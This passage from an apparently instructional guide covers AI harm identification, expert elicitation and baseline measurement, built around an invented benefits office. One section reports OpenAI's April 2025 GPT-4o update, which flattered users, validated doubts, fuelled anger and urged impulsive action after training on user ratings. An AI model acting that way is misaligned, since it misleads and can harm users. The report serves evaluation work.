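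Real incidents are a useful check on invented stories. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) matches a new product with similar cases from a collection of 2,034 AI incidents. The first version compared products and incidents on eight features, such as the technology, the industry and the intended users, but none covered people who are affected without using the product. After 21 people had tried the tool, the researchers added 13 features, including vulnerable groups and existing safeguards. They report that the expanded version beat a generic search in 91% of comparisons, but they used a language model to judge the results. The most instructive incident can come from another field. The benefits office, for example, may learn more from the English tests than from another city's benefits software, because the Home Office also acted on flags without knowing how many were false.

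Researchers judged these tools by counting harms, rating them or comparing lists, without waiting to see which of the predicted harms came true. The evidence therefore shows that the tools make lists longer and often more varied, but not that they catch the harms that matter most. It makes sense for a team to write its own entries first, then use a model to look for gaps, and allow plenty of time for deleting entries. The nine specialists whom Buçinca and colleagues interviewed found harms with the tool that they would not have thought of, but warned that it could replace thinking up harms with the demanding job of reviewing them. A team cannot use a model to find out what lay people and professionals each notice.

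### Scoring severity and likelihood

The Special Competitive Studies Project's framework breaks severity down into how badly the harm affects people, how widely it spreads, whether it falls mainly on one group, and how long it lasts. Likelihood covers how probable and frequent the harm is, whether anyone would notice the problem in time, and whether people can opt out. These are good questions, but the framework lets users answer each with a score from 1 to 5, and those scores deserve less trust than the questions.

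In the Farsight study, seven people with experience in responsible AI, including four of the paper's authors, rated 989 harms, with three raters for each. Their agreement was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The raters in the workshop study by Govers and colleagues agreed much better, though on a different measure, so consistent scoring may be possible. Still, one person's score is weak evidence. At least two people should score each entry separately and write down their reasons. If their scores are far apart, they have probably imagined different chains of events, and the entry needs to be more specific.

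Multiplying severity by likelihood can mislead, just as multiplying the scores for affected groups can. Suppose the office gives eviction a severity of 5 and a likelihood of 1, and a second request for the same payslips a severity of 2 and a likelihood of 5. Eviction then scores 5 and the payslip request 10. But the severity and likelihood numbers only put the harms in order, and the Special Competitive Studies Project warns that a 4 is not exactly twice as much as a 2. The office could just as well have labelled its five levels of severity 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100. The same harms would then score 100 for eviction and 15 for the payslip request.

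Averaging has the same defect, yet the framework suggests it as one way to combine scores. A category with one harm scored 5 and four scored 1 averages 1.8, which is lower than the average for a category with five harms scored 2. The framework also suggests checking whether any harm passes a threshold, which is a better rule. The office can keep severity and likelihood in separate columns and keep any entry with the highest severity on the list, however unlikely it seems.

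None of this applies to real counts. If 1,000 families a year faced an investigation and 2 in every 1,000 lost their home as a result, the office could multiply the two figures and expect two families a year to lose their homes. Once testing produces such figures, they should replace the scores.

### Faults to look for in a finished list

The Department of Defense's examples of statements of concern show how easily entries become generic. One is that the AI "provides risks to individuals from vulnerable populations", with no mention of which people or what risks. Another is that new behaviour will emerge after launch, "possibly generating negative outcomes", with no mention of who would be affected. The Department had to keep its examples general because it wrote them for projects of every kind, but a team can be more specific about its own project. An entry that could go unchanged into another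 project's list needs to name the group affected and the chain of events that would lead to the harm.

The examples are also all risks, although the toolkit invites users to list opportunities too. Many organisations record the gains separately, in the business case, as gains to the organisation, such as hours saved, fraud prevented and costs cut. The harms are then listed without naming who would suffer them, and a typical entry is "potential bias". Putting gains and losses in one list, with the affected group beside each, makes it obvious if every gain goes to the office and every loss to the applicants.

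A related mistake is to take the gains for granted and demand proof of the losses. Even the Special Competitive Studies Project's paired tables are slightly biased this way, since users rate a harm on eight factors and a benefit on six. The benefit table leaves out whether anyone would notice a failure in time and whether people can opt out. Both factors matter for benefits too, because a promised saving can fail to appear without anyone noticing, and applicants may not want an improvement they can't refuse. Teams can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss a real gain as sales talk. Requiring the same standard of evidence for gains and losses guards against both mistakes. For example, a team that accepts a supplier's forecast as evidence of time saved should also accept an advice charity's forecast as evidence of hardship.

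### Effects that nobody foresees

Unintended effects can be easy to foresee. In 2020 the British government used an algorithm to set school-leavers' grades after exams were cancelled because of the pandemic. Buçinca and colleagues report that about 40% of students received lower grades than expected, poorer students suffered most, and universities struggled with unexpected numbers of new students. The effect on universities was foreseeable because they use these grades to decide whom to admit.

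Teams can foresee other effects but not their size. They may expect some people to stop applying for benefits, for example, without knowing how many. Nobody will foresee some effects at all. The Department of Defense's *RAI Toolkit* asks teams to consider second- and third-order effects and unintended uses, which is sensible, though a team can only consider what it can imagine. The toolkit's examples also recommend appointing people to watch for new behaviour after launch, another sensible precaution.

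Open-ended testing can extend the list a little further because it looks for no particular result, whereas most tests check an entry already on the list. The office might give six caseworkers a week with the system and a set of realistic cases, and ask them only to write down whatever surprises them. It might also invite volunteers to try to get a false claim past the system, or give the investigator's letter to ten people and watch what they do with it. The team adds each surprise to the list and can then test it properly.

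Such a week can reveal problems but can't rule them out. If something goes wrong in one case in 1,000, a test with 200 cases has only about an 18% chance of showing it. Slow effects, such as caseworkers losing the skill to spot a false claim themselves, won't show up in a week either, so they belong with the effects to monitor after launch.

### Four entries for the benefits office

Staff at the invented office now write its entries. They estimate that caseworkers currently choose about 1,000 of the 10,000 applications a year for investigation, and that of those 1,000, 700 have nothing wrong with them, 200 contain an honest mistake and 100 are fraudulent. All these figures are invented.

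| | Wrongful investigation | Missed letter | Time saved | Mistakes caught early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group | Honest applicants | Applicants with limited command of the language | The 30 caseworkers who now choose the cases | Applicants who made an honest mistake and receive too much |
| Gain or loss | Loss of income for some weeks; worry | Loss of the benefit | Gain of time for other work | Gain: a smaller debt to repay |
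| Chain of events | The system selects an application with nothing wrong; the investigator holds the payment; the rent falls due | The system selects the application; the applicant misunderstands the letter or never gets it; the deadline passes; the office closes the claim | The system selects the cases; caseworkers stop searching applications for signs of fraud; they decide claims faster | The system selects the application soon after it arrives; the investigator corrects the figure before much money has gone out |
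| Severity | Medium; high for families without savings | High | Low | Medium |
| Likelihood | Certain for some; unknown whether for more people than now | About 1 in 10 of those who are sent a letter | Likely, if caseworkers trust the selection | Unknown |
| Number a year | About 700 now | About 15 | 30 people, about 1,000 hours in all | Up to 200 now |
| Can anyone undo it? | The delay, yes; an eviction, hardly ever | Only if the applicant appeals in time | Yes, while staff can still choose cases themselves | No need; the debt never arises |
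| Evidence for | More false alarms than under the present process, or longer delays | More unanswered letters in this group than in others | Fewer hours spent on choosing and investigating together | Smaller overpayments when investigators find the mistake |
| Evidence against | Fewer false alarms and no longer delays | Equal response rates, including among people without a stable address | Caseworkers recheck the selection, or investigations increase | The system finds the same mistakes no sooner |

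Wrongful investigation already happens 700 times a year without any AI. It would be wrong to count all 700 against the new system or to ignore them because they are familiar. The entry is for how many more or fewer wrongful investigations there would be with the new system, which the office can't know until it has measured the present process.

The missed letter affects far fewer people. If the system selects applicants with limited command of the language in proportion to their numbers, about 150 of them will face an investigation, and at the present rate about 15 will miss the deadline. If it selects them twice as often, about 30 will. This entry would rank last of the four by numbers alone, but the office puts it near the top because those people could lose the whole benefit.

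The time saved is a less certain gain than it looks, because it depends on the other entries. Caseworkers spend about six minutes per application deciding whether to investigate, which comes to 1,000 hours a year. An investigation takes about ten hours, so 100 extra investigations would use up the entire saving. The office also has to decide how to use the spare hours. Applicants gain too if caseworkers use them to settle claims sooner, but if the office cuts posts instead, some of the 30 caseworkers will need a separate entry under losses.

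## Working with domain experts and affected people

Staff at the invented office wrote those four entries without asking any applicants, interpreters or charity advisers. They may have the chains of events wrong, or may have missed a worse one. The next step is to show the list to domain experts, people with working knowledge of the field gained through a profession or experience. MITRE counts patients as well as doctors as domain experts, so a person who has claimed benefits for ten years qualifies.

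### What each person knows

Professionals know the exceptions and how to handle them. A welfare lawyer could tell the team that a fruit picker's payslips stop every winter, and that a model might wrongly flag the gap as hidden income. She might add that experienced advisers attach a letter from the farm to prevent this misunderstanding.

Front-line staff know what the office does in practice. The manual may require investigators to write to the applicant and wait, while in practice they phone first because so many letters are returned undelivered. A tester who relies on the manual will compare the new system with a process that staff don't follow.

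Applicants know the burdens the process puts on them. To get proof of address, someone may have to lose a morning's wages and ask a favour of a landlord who is already losing patience, but the office records only that the document arrived.

Domain experts and affected people all have a partial view. Investigators meet only the people they investigate, a charity adviser meets mainly people in trouble, and an applicant may know only her own case. The team therefore needs to involve all three early. At a workshop described in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), Kenneth Holstein of Carnegie Mellon University said that even projects that involve front-line workers and community members rarely let them help design the measures. He recommended asking domain experts what success would look like before anyone builds the tool.

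### Choosing and paying a panel

Reputation is a poor guide to which experts will make good predictions. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) asked 76 people to predict measurements on the Great Barrier Reef, such as water temperature and the density of a coral-eating starfish, and later compared the predictions with the real figures. Neither years of experience nor self-rated expertise predicted accuracy, and the most accurate participants were not among those whom colleagues had recommended. Nearly everyone in the study knew something about reefs, so the result doesn't justify choosing people with no relevant knowledge. But once a test team has people who understand the questions, it gains little by holding out for the most eminent experts.

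Adding people to a group improves its results only up to a point. After discussion, six of the eight small groups in the study were more accurate than three-quarters of the individuals, but pooling all 58 people who finished gave no better results than an average group of five to nine. About a quarter of the participants dropped out. The benefits office therefore invites 16 people and ends up with 12: three investigators, two other caseworkers, a welfare lawyer, a charity adviser, an interpreter, and four past or present applicants. Two of the applicants have limited command of the language, and one gave up applying after an investigation.

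The caseworkers attend during working hours and the adviser's charity pays her salary, so the applicants will be the only unpaid participants unless the office pays them. A token sum is not enough for work that takes several days. In *Particip-AI*, Mun, Jiang and colleagues (2024) paid $9.67 an hour for an online survey that took most people about 25 minutes, or roughly $4 each. The office would do better to pay applicants the rate it pays the lawyer for the same meeting, whatever the applicants conclude. It should also check that the fee won't reduce their benefit or, worse, show up as undeclared income and trigger an investigation.

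The experts need to test a working copy of the system on cases they choose themselves, because a supplier's demonstration will feature cases the system handles well. Applicants will never use the software, so the office should show them the letter and phone call they would receive and tell them how long they would wait.

Suppliers can answer questions but shouldn't choose the panel, pay it or sit in while it judges. The manager should stay out too, since the investigators report to her and the applicants depend on her office for their rent. It also helps to hide where an output came from. The office can mix applications that caseworkers selected with ones the software selected, remove the labels, and ask the panel which deserve an investigation.

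### Private estimates, discussion, revised estimates

If the team puts everyone in a room, people may adopt the rating given by the first or most senior speaker. The Delphi method avoids this by collecting opinions anonymously, in rounds. Each person gives a rating with reasons, reads what the others wrote and may then change the rating. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used three rounds with 272 AI experts to rank 24 kinds of risk.

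The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate) adds a discussion between two rounds of private estimates. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, describes it in enough detail for a small office to follow.

1. **Write a question with a numerical answer.** The invented office asks: "Of every 100 honest applicants under investigation, how many fall behind with their rent before it ends?" Two people outside the panel check the wording.
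2. **Collect private estimates.** Each person gives the lowest plausible figure, the highest, a best guess, and how sure they are that the truth lies between the first two. The extremes come first so that people don't cling to their best guess. Panel members may consult anyone except one another.
3. **Put the ranges on the same scale.** One applicant answers 10, 40 and 20, and is 60% sure. To turn this into an 80% range, the analyst multiplies the distance from the best guess to each end by 80/60, which gives about 7 to 47.
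4. **Show everyone the results under code names, and discuss them.** The facilitator asks people at both ends for their reasons. The aim is to clear up misunderstandings and share evidence, without pressing anyone to agree.
5. **Collect a second private estimate.** The analyst averages these and reports the individual estimates beside the average.

In the first round, the office's investigators guess between 2 and 4, while the charity adviser guesses 60. When the panel discusses the gap, it learns that the investigators had counted only applicants who mentioned their arrears, and the adviser had been thinking of her clients, who come to her because they are in trouble. Some people had also counted rent that was a day late, so the panel agrees to count only rent more than a week late. In the second round the guesses run from 8 to 30 and average 17. For the 700 honest applicants whom the office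 now investigates each year, the average guess implies about 119 people, and the individual guesses imply between 56 and 210.

In one of the reef groups, one person's high guess for the starfish raised the average first guess to 10.16 per survey tow, although everyone else had guessed 0.5 or less. After discussion the average fell to 0.32, closer to the true figure of 0.14. Most corrections were smaller, but 36 of the 44 people who changed a best guess became more accurate overall. Hemming and colleagues had no control group, so some of the improvement may have come simply from asking people to think again.

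The office could use another method. *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols*, by Soares, Colson and colleagues, compares five for use in health care. Whichever method the office uses, the result is still an opinion. Saeri and colleagues' experts put the chance of catastrophic harm within five years at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks, but the researchers warn that such figures summarise what experts believe and are not tested frequencies. Until the office can measure rent arrears, it can use the panel's estimate of 17 to help work out how large a test it will need.

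### Recording disagreement

The IDEA protocol is for questions of fact. It can't settle how many false alarms are too many, and averaging the answers to such a question can produce a position that nobody holds.

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI Safety Testing* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot responses on eight factors after a 90-minute practice session with the scales. Their overall agreement was 0.15 out of 1, little better than chance. They disagreed modestly more about suicide than about attention disorders, where less is at stake.

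The psychiatrists agreed least about whether a chatbot had made its limits clear. One gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2 out of 5 because they lacked an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if the chatbot didn't claim to offer therapy and suggested professional help. When the second gave a 4, the first nearly always gave a 2. A developer who saw only the average of 3 would think the responses were middling, when one expert thought they were good and the other thought they lacked something essential.

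More specific questions may reduce some of the disagreement between clinicians. In Bentley, Belli and colleagues' *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), clinicians used a 30-item form to record particular behaviours, such as whether the chatbot asked directly about suicidal thoughts. Three clinicians rated each of 90 simulated conversations, and their agreement was 0.77. But all six clinicians in the study worked for Spring Health, the company behind the test, and received feedback as they worked, whereas Jafari and colleagues deliberately chose psychiatrists with different approaches. It isn't clear how much of the agreement came from the form and how much from the shared employer. Clinicians can also agree that a chatbot gave no reminder that it was an AI but disagree about how much this matters.

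The record should therefore separate disagreements that a test could settle from those that somebody has to decide. The invented office's record might look like this.

| Question | Positions | What the office does |
|---|---|---|
| How many honest applicants fall behind with the rent during an investigation? | Investigators: 8 to 12 in 100. Applicants: 20 to 25. Charity adviser: 30. | Measures it under the present process, with a sample large enough to tell 10 from 25 |
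| Does an unanswered letter suggest fraud? | Two investigators: often. Interpreter and applicants: it usually means that the person didn't get the letter or didn't understand it. | Phones or visits a sample of people who didn't reply |
| Should payment stop while the office waits for documents? | Investigators: yes, because the office seldom recovers money paid in error. Applicants: no, because the landlord won't wait. | Sends both arguments, in the panel's own words, to the official who decides |

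On the last question, splitting the difference would mean paying half the benefit. Nobody on the panel proposed that, and it could still leave the rent unpaid.

### OpenAI's release of April 2025

OpenAI has described a case in which expert unease conflicted with user data. On 24 April 2025 it began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a model used in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that its responses were excessively geared to pleasing users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that, as well as flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

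Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests, and the results generally looked good. It also gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of its own expert testers talked to the model and reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of the testers explicitly named sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but its pre-release checks did not include a test for it.

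The company chose to rely on the favourable figures over the testers' impressions, and has since called the release "the wrong call". By Sunday, three days after the release began, it could see the problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

The users' approval was part of the problem, because people tend to like being agreed with. One change in OpenAI's update was to train the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the company thinks probably made it more agreeable. These ratings can show that people enjoyed a conversation, but not that it did them any good. They also can't replace consulting affected people, since nobody asked the users what they feared or what happened to them afterwards.

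OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and in some cases let volunteers try a model before release. It also committed to blocking a release if testers judged the model's behaviour to be bad, even when the user figures looked good. In August it reported that GPT-5, its new default model, was less sycophantic.

This is the company's own account, and the testers were experienced model designers working for it, not clinicians or vulnerable users. A hunch should prompt a test rather than settle the decision, because some hunches are wrong and a company that stopped for each one would release nothing. Here, the testers could have described the same dispute to the model twice, once from each side, and checked whether it told both parties they were right. At the benefits office, if an applicant on the panel says the investigator's letter feels like an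 accusation, the team can write a gentler one and compare how many people reply to each.

### The clinicians

By October 2025 OpenAI was using outside experts on a much larger scale. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes work with more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners. Some wrote ideal responses for the model to learn from, some rated its answers, and others advised on the approach. Psychiatrists and psychologists compared more than 1,800 responses to serious situations, such as signs of psychosis or suicidal thoughts. They found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable responses from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o.

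The clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time on whether a response was desirable, which OpenAI called "fair" agreement. Raters would agree fairly often even by guessing. If two raters each approved half of all responses at random, they would agree 50% of the time, and an observed 74% is about halfway from there to perfect agreement. If they each approved 80% at random, they would agree 68% of the time, and 74% is only about a fifth of the way. With raters who disagree this often, a difference of a few percentage points between two models would mean little, but a drop of 39% or more is harder to dismiss.

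The work also led OpenAI to add checks for emotional reliance on the chatbot and for mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard testing of future models. However, the raters were all clinicians, who can judge whether a reply follows good practice but not how it feels to the user who receives it. OpenAI does not say in its account whether any of the clinicians who wrote ideal responses also rated the results. A test team should keep the two jobs separate, because people tend to approve of answers that resemble their own.

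### What the public, affected people and experts foresee

Mun and colleagues asked 295 people in the United States, recruited in equal numbers from several ethnic and age groups, to imagine uses for a general-purpose AI system. Each participant chose one use and described the good it could do and the harm it could do through misuse or failure. They then answered the same questions about a world in which nobody developed it.

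Their answers overlapped with experts' published lists of harms but also included new ones. For example, participants worried that a failing medical system would make people trust doctors less. The harm they expected from not developing a use predicted their final verdict better than the harm they expected from developing it. This is a good reason for the benefits office to ask its panel members what they would lose if the office kept its present process. Many people will find the question hard, and about one in six of the survey's participants thought that not developing their chosen use would do no harm. The survey is limited as evidence of how lay people compare with experts, because Mun and colleagues compared the answers with existing lists and did not put the same questions to experts.

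Surveys of both AI experts and the public have found large differences between the two groups. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) cites an American survey in which AI experts were significantly more optimistic than the public about medical care, the economy and education. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) cites another in which voters thought risks to society were both more likely and more serious than AI experts did. Members of the public also differ among themselves. About a third of Mun's participants mentioned economic harm, including lost jobs, while 122 Germans in a 2023 survey, also cited in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, thought threats to their careers were unlikely.

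None of this shows which group is right. The experts in these surveys know about AI but not necessarily about welfare or medicine, and a member of the public may never have claimed a benefit. Saeri and colleagues' panel, which judged AI users and the general public to be the most vulnerable to AI's risks, was made up of AI experts. A benefits office would learn more from a study that asked claimants, caseworkers and engineers about the same system. Without such a study, the office has to compare the three groups itself, by keeping their first-round answers separate.

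### When consultation changes something

OpenAI's clinicians changed both a model and its tests. Spring Health published a first version of its suicide-risk test in October 2025, then spent several months collecting comments from clinicians, developers and people with experience of suicidal thoughts. Bentley and colleagues say that the developers incorporated this feedback, but they don't say who prompted which changes. In the Dutch welfare study, a remark by ombudsman staff about out-of-date records became a full scenario.

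Other consultations have changed little. New York City requires companies to audit automated hiring tools for bias by race, ethnicity and sex, but not disability. Alex Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology said at the National Academies workshop that advocates who asked about the omission were told disability would be too hard to measure. Amsterdam piloted a welfare fraud model despite objections from its council of benefits claimants.

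In these few cases, people had more influence when their contribution became part of a test, as a rating, a scoring rule or a scenario, than when they gave an opinion on something nearly finished. The organisations themselves reported most of the successes, so the pattern is only suggestive, but it supports bringing the panel in before the test plan is final.

### Objections to participation

Critics often say that participation is for show, since an office can hold a meeting, change nothing, and still say publicly that it consulted claimants. To address this, MITRE recommends giving everyone on the team equal power over decisions and considering whether to give affected communities a vote on what counts as success. That may go too far for a public office, where an official remains answerable for the decision and four applicants can't claim to speak for everyone behind 10,000 applications.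 But the office can give the panel the right to add tests to the plan and require the manager to answer every rejected recommendation in writing. An auditor can then check whether the panel changed the plan. An office that has already made all the decisions that matter shouldn't convene a panel.

Representatives can also stop speaking for the people they represent. A charity that depends on the city for funding may soften its criticism, and a claimant who has sat on panels for five years may come to think like a manager. To guard against this, the office can recruit some applicants at random from its records, replace part of the panel each year, and let members publish a dissent. New members have to learn how the system works, so it makes sense to keep a few experienced ones without relying on them alone.

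Consultation also takes time. Hemming and colleagues' guide allows two weeks to four months for preparation and another two to six weeks to collect the estimates. The labour can be modest, since 12 people working ten hours each is 120 hours, as much as the office spends on 12 of its 1,000 investigations a year. The delay may matter more. Nobody yet knows whether the new system would halve the 700 wrongful investigations, but if it did, waiting two months would put about 58 more honest applicants through one. The office can avoid most of the delay by running the panel while it is still negotiating with suppliers.

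Finally, experts may defend the present process because it is theirs. Thirty caseworkers stand to lose a task, and perhaps their jobs, so a manager might discount their warning that the software will miss the cases that matter. Their interest in the outcome is a reason to check the warning, but it doesn't make the warning false. The team can ask them which frauds the software will miss and how many of those they catch themselves, which may be fewer than they think.

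## Measuring the process the system would replace

The invented office can find out how many errors its caseworkers catch, and it should do so before it tests any software, because a new system's error rate means little without the old one's. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reports that software in a Thai screening programme for diabetic eye disease missed about 9% of the patients whose sight was in danger, while retina specialists reading the same images missed about 15% and raised false alarms about as often. Without the specialists' results, the software's miss rate could look like a reason to reject it.

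It also matters whether the old and new processes make the same mistakes. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of a widely used warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening condition. The system missed 67% of patients with sepsis, yet raised alerts for 18% of all hospital patients. Despite these seemingly poor figures, a hospital would still need to know which patients its own staff were catching, because an alert may save the life of someone nobody suspected had sepsis but achieves little for someone already being treated.

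Amsterdam set out to make such a comparison when it piloted its welfare fraud model. The city said in the Dutch register of public algorithms that it would determine after the pilot whether the new way of working was better for its citizens. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative journalism organisation, found that the city's internal documents also stressed the aim of outperforming human caseworkers. Nobody can judge whether the city met either aim without knowing how well the caseworkers perform.

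### Describing the work as people do it

The US Department of Defense, in the overview of responsible AI on its Tradewind AI site, asks project teams how they will establish baseline figures. Existing records are the easiest source, but they can be incomplete. At the invented office, the manual requires caseworkers to open a file for every investigation, and the staff based their earlier estimate on the roughly 1,000 files opened each year. But an observer who sits beside the caseworkers notices that they often hold an application, ask for another payslip and wait. They open a file only if the payslip reveals an error; otherwise, they release the payment and record nothing.

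The caseworkers keep a tally for six weeks. From this the team estimates that caseworkers make about 500 unrecorded checks a year that find nothing wrong, each taking about two hours. The office therefore investigates 1,500 applications a year, not 1,000, and raises 1,200 false alarms, not 700, while still finding 300 errors.

Observation is a good way to find invisible work, which a process needs but no procedure records. People tend to follow the manual when watched, so an observer should stay for several days and promise that no manager will use the notes to judge anyone. Interviews can then help explain what the observer saw. Asking "How do you handle a missing payslip?" usually gets the official answer, so it is better to ask a caseworker to show how they handled the last one.

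The team traces perhaps 30 randomly chosen applications, including some that people abandoned, from the first form to the last payment, and records working time and waiting time separately. An investigation that takes ten hours of work might last 34 days, including 21 days while the applicant collects documents and six before anyone reads them. Software that only selects cases to investigate would not shorten either wait.

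Timing the existing process can correct wrong estimates of how long it takes. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) describes a state that timed checks on applications for SNAP, the main American food aid programme. Experienced caseworkers needed less than five minutes to check a case for income errors, and about seven and a half for a broader check. A manager who had guessed ten minutes for the income check would have planned for at most half the checks that staff could do.

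Complaints and appeals show where a process hurts people but not how often, since many people never complain. People also win appeals for reasons unrelated to the original mistake, as with the English tests. The team can read 50 complaints and appeals to look for chains of events it has missed.

Keeping several measures separate helps, because an agency that tracked only payment errors could improve its figure by taking longer over every application. The New Mexico Health Care Authority's *FFY 2025 SNAP Performance Report* (2026) lists separate targets for payment errors, case and procedural errors, and processing applications on time.

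### Commonwealth Bank's phone calls

Measurements also have to cover a long enough period. In June 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia put an AI voice bot on its customer enquiry line, according to the union quoted in iTnews' *CBA AI 'voice bot' deployment linked to review of 45 roles*. The bot asked callers what they needed and sent them to a specialist when appropriate. ITPro's *Australia's biggest bank cut staff for AI, then it backtracked* reports that at the end of July the bank announced it would cut 45 customer service jobs because the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week.

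Staff told their union that calls were in fact rising, and that managers were offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer the phones. The union took the bank to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. In August the bank withdrew the cuts and apologised. It told Information Age, in *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts, admits error*, that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations". The Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong* reports that management admitted it had not properly considered that a rise in calls would continue for months. The reversal did not undo all the harm. Kathryn Sullivan, who had worked at the bank for 25 years and helped test a chatbot's responses, chose not to return.

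The union also complained that the bank would not be open about its call volumes, so outsiders can't tell how well the bot worked. Both sides could have been right. If staff used to take 50,000 calls a week, demand rose by 5,000, and the bot dealt with 2,000 of them, staff would still have had 3,000 more calls than before.

The bank announced the cuts within two months of the launch. If calls vary with the season, it would have needed at least a year of weekly figures from before the launch. It would also have needed records of overtime, team leaders' time on the phones, and callers who hung up before anyone answered, because a count of answered calls leaves these out.

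### Pain points for staff and applicants

The benefits office's team uses its notes to list the pain points and work out whether the new system would remove each one, leave it unchanged or move it to someone else. The team then adds any that the system would create. Here are five entries from the invented list.

| Pain point | Who bears it now | Probable effect of the AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Spending six minutes per application deciding whether to investigate | 30 caseworkers | Removes it, if they trust the selection |
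| Sending in the same payslips twice | Applicants | Leaves it alone |
| Waiting six days for someone to read the documents | Applicants and their families | Leaves it alone, or lengthens the wait if investigations increase |
| Settling a small doubt with an informal check | Mainly caseworkers | Moves it to applicants, who get a formal letter and a deadline |
| Explaining why the office chose a case | Hardly anyone, since investigators can ask the caseworker | Creates it for investigators and appeal staff |

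When a system moves a burden from one group to another, the shift is easy to miss because the first group's figures improve. If the software replaced the informal checks with formal investigations, caseworkers would save the 1,000 hours they spend on those checks. But applicants would have more letters to answer, and some would take them to an advice charity, whose hours don't appear in the office's accounts. The office would also lose time overall, because 500 formal investigations at ten hours each would take 5,000 hours.

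Some steps that take time also have benefits. For example, a caseworker who phones about a payslip may learn that the family has moved and correct the address, so the next letter arrives. The team should ask what else a step achieves before counting its removal as a gain.

### The Thai eye clinics

Google's eye-screening system is an early example of a case where only observation revealed certain problems. Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness if doctors don't catch the damage early. Thailand had about 4.5 million diabetes patients but only 200 retina specialists, so nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the images to a specialist elsewhere. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics over eight months.

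Under the old process, nurses could often tell that an eye looked abnormal but not how serious the damage was. They typically emailed normal-looking images in batches covering several weeks, and the specialist usually replied within one or two weeks. For worrying images, some nurses used instant messaging and got an answer in days, or occasionally hours.

The measured wait under the existing process depends on when measurement starts. If a specialist answers an email within two weeks, but the patient's photograph was already several weeks old when the email was sent, the patient has waited much longer than two weeks. MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020) put the whole process at up to ten weeks.

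The software could identify signs of disease with more than 90% accuracy and, in principle, give a result in under ten minutes. But in the clinics, nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the software rejected more than a fifth of the images as too poor to judge. Testers can easily leave rejected images out of an accuracy rate because they are neither correct nor wrong answers, but the patients had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. Slow internet connections caused further delays. One nurse said her clinic had screened only ten patients in the first two hours, although people had been waiting since 6 a.m. Some nurses discouraged patients from joining the study because a referral could take time and cost them money, according to NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI*.

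The software shortened the wait for a result but created a new burden, heaviest for patients without a car or an easy way to take time off. The researchers reduced this burden by having eye specialists review the images the software rejected, alongside the medical records, instead of referring those patients automatically, as Beede (2020) explains in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*. To judge whether a rejection rate of over a fifth was worse than before, a tester would also need to know how often specialists had found photographs unusable under the old process.

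The researchers also found gains that an accuracy test would not have measured. Some nurses hoped to improve their own readings by comparing them with the software's, or to use its results to support their judgement when doctors dismissed it. Nurses could also refer patients sooner when they got a positive result immediately.

Google and its partners in India, Thailand and Australia have since used the model for over a million screenings, according to Google Research. The 2022 comparison is good evidence that the software reads images at least as well as specialists. But it doesn't show whether patients get treatment sooner, which depends on what happens after the reading.

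### The missing-outcome problem

In the 2022 comparison, a separate panel of retina specialists supplied the correct answers. A benefits office has no such panel. It finds out whether an application contains an error only by investigating it, so it doesn't know how many of the 8,500 it doesn't investigate contain one.

Researchers call this the selective labels problem, which arises when a decision determines what anyone can find out afterwards. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) gives the example of bail, where a judge must release defendants before researchers can see whether they return to court or are arrested again. In child welfare, some outcomes, such as foster care placement, are visible only for the cases that staff chose to investigate.

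This problem makes it hard to compare the old process fairly with the new one. Suppose the AI system also selects 1,500 applications, and caseworkers had investigated only 900 of them. If the team counts the other 600 as false alarms, it penalises the system for disagreeing with the caseworkers. If the team leaves them out, it tests the system only on cases that caseworkers already found suspicious and ignores those where the system might help most.

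Statistics can fill only part of the gap. The team could estimate the missing outcomes from investigated applications that look similar on paper, but a caseworker may have investigated those because of something unrecorded, such as a hesitant answer on the phone. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives only partial answers for that situation. It gets a single answer only by assuming that the recorded data account for who was selected, and that every kind of case had some chance of being selected and some chance of being passed over.

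In *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025) propose that insurers whose models learn from past investigations choose claims to investigate partly at random, instead of investigating only those the model ranks highest.

### Auditing a random sample

The most direct remedy is to check a random sample of the applications that nobody investigated. The invented office samples 850 of these 8,500 applications, and its auditors find an error in 30 of the 850.

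1. **Find the error rate in the sample.** It is 30 ÷ 850, or about 3.53%.
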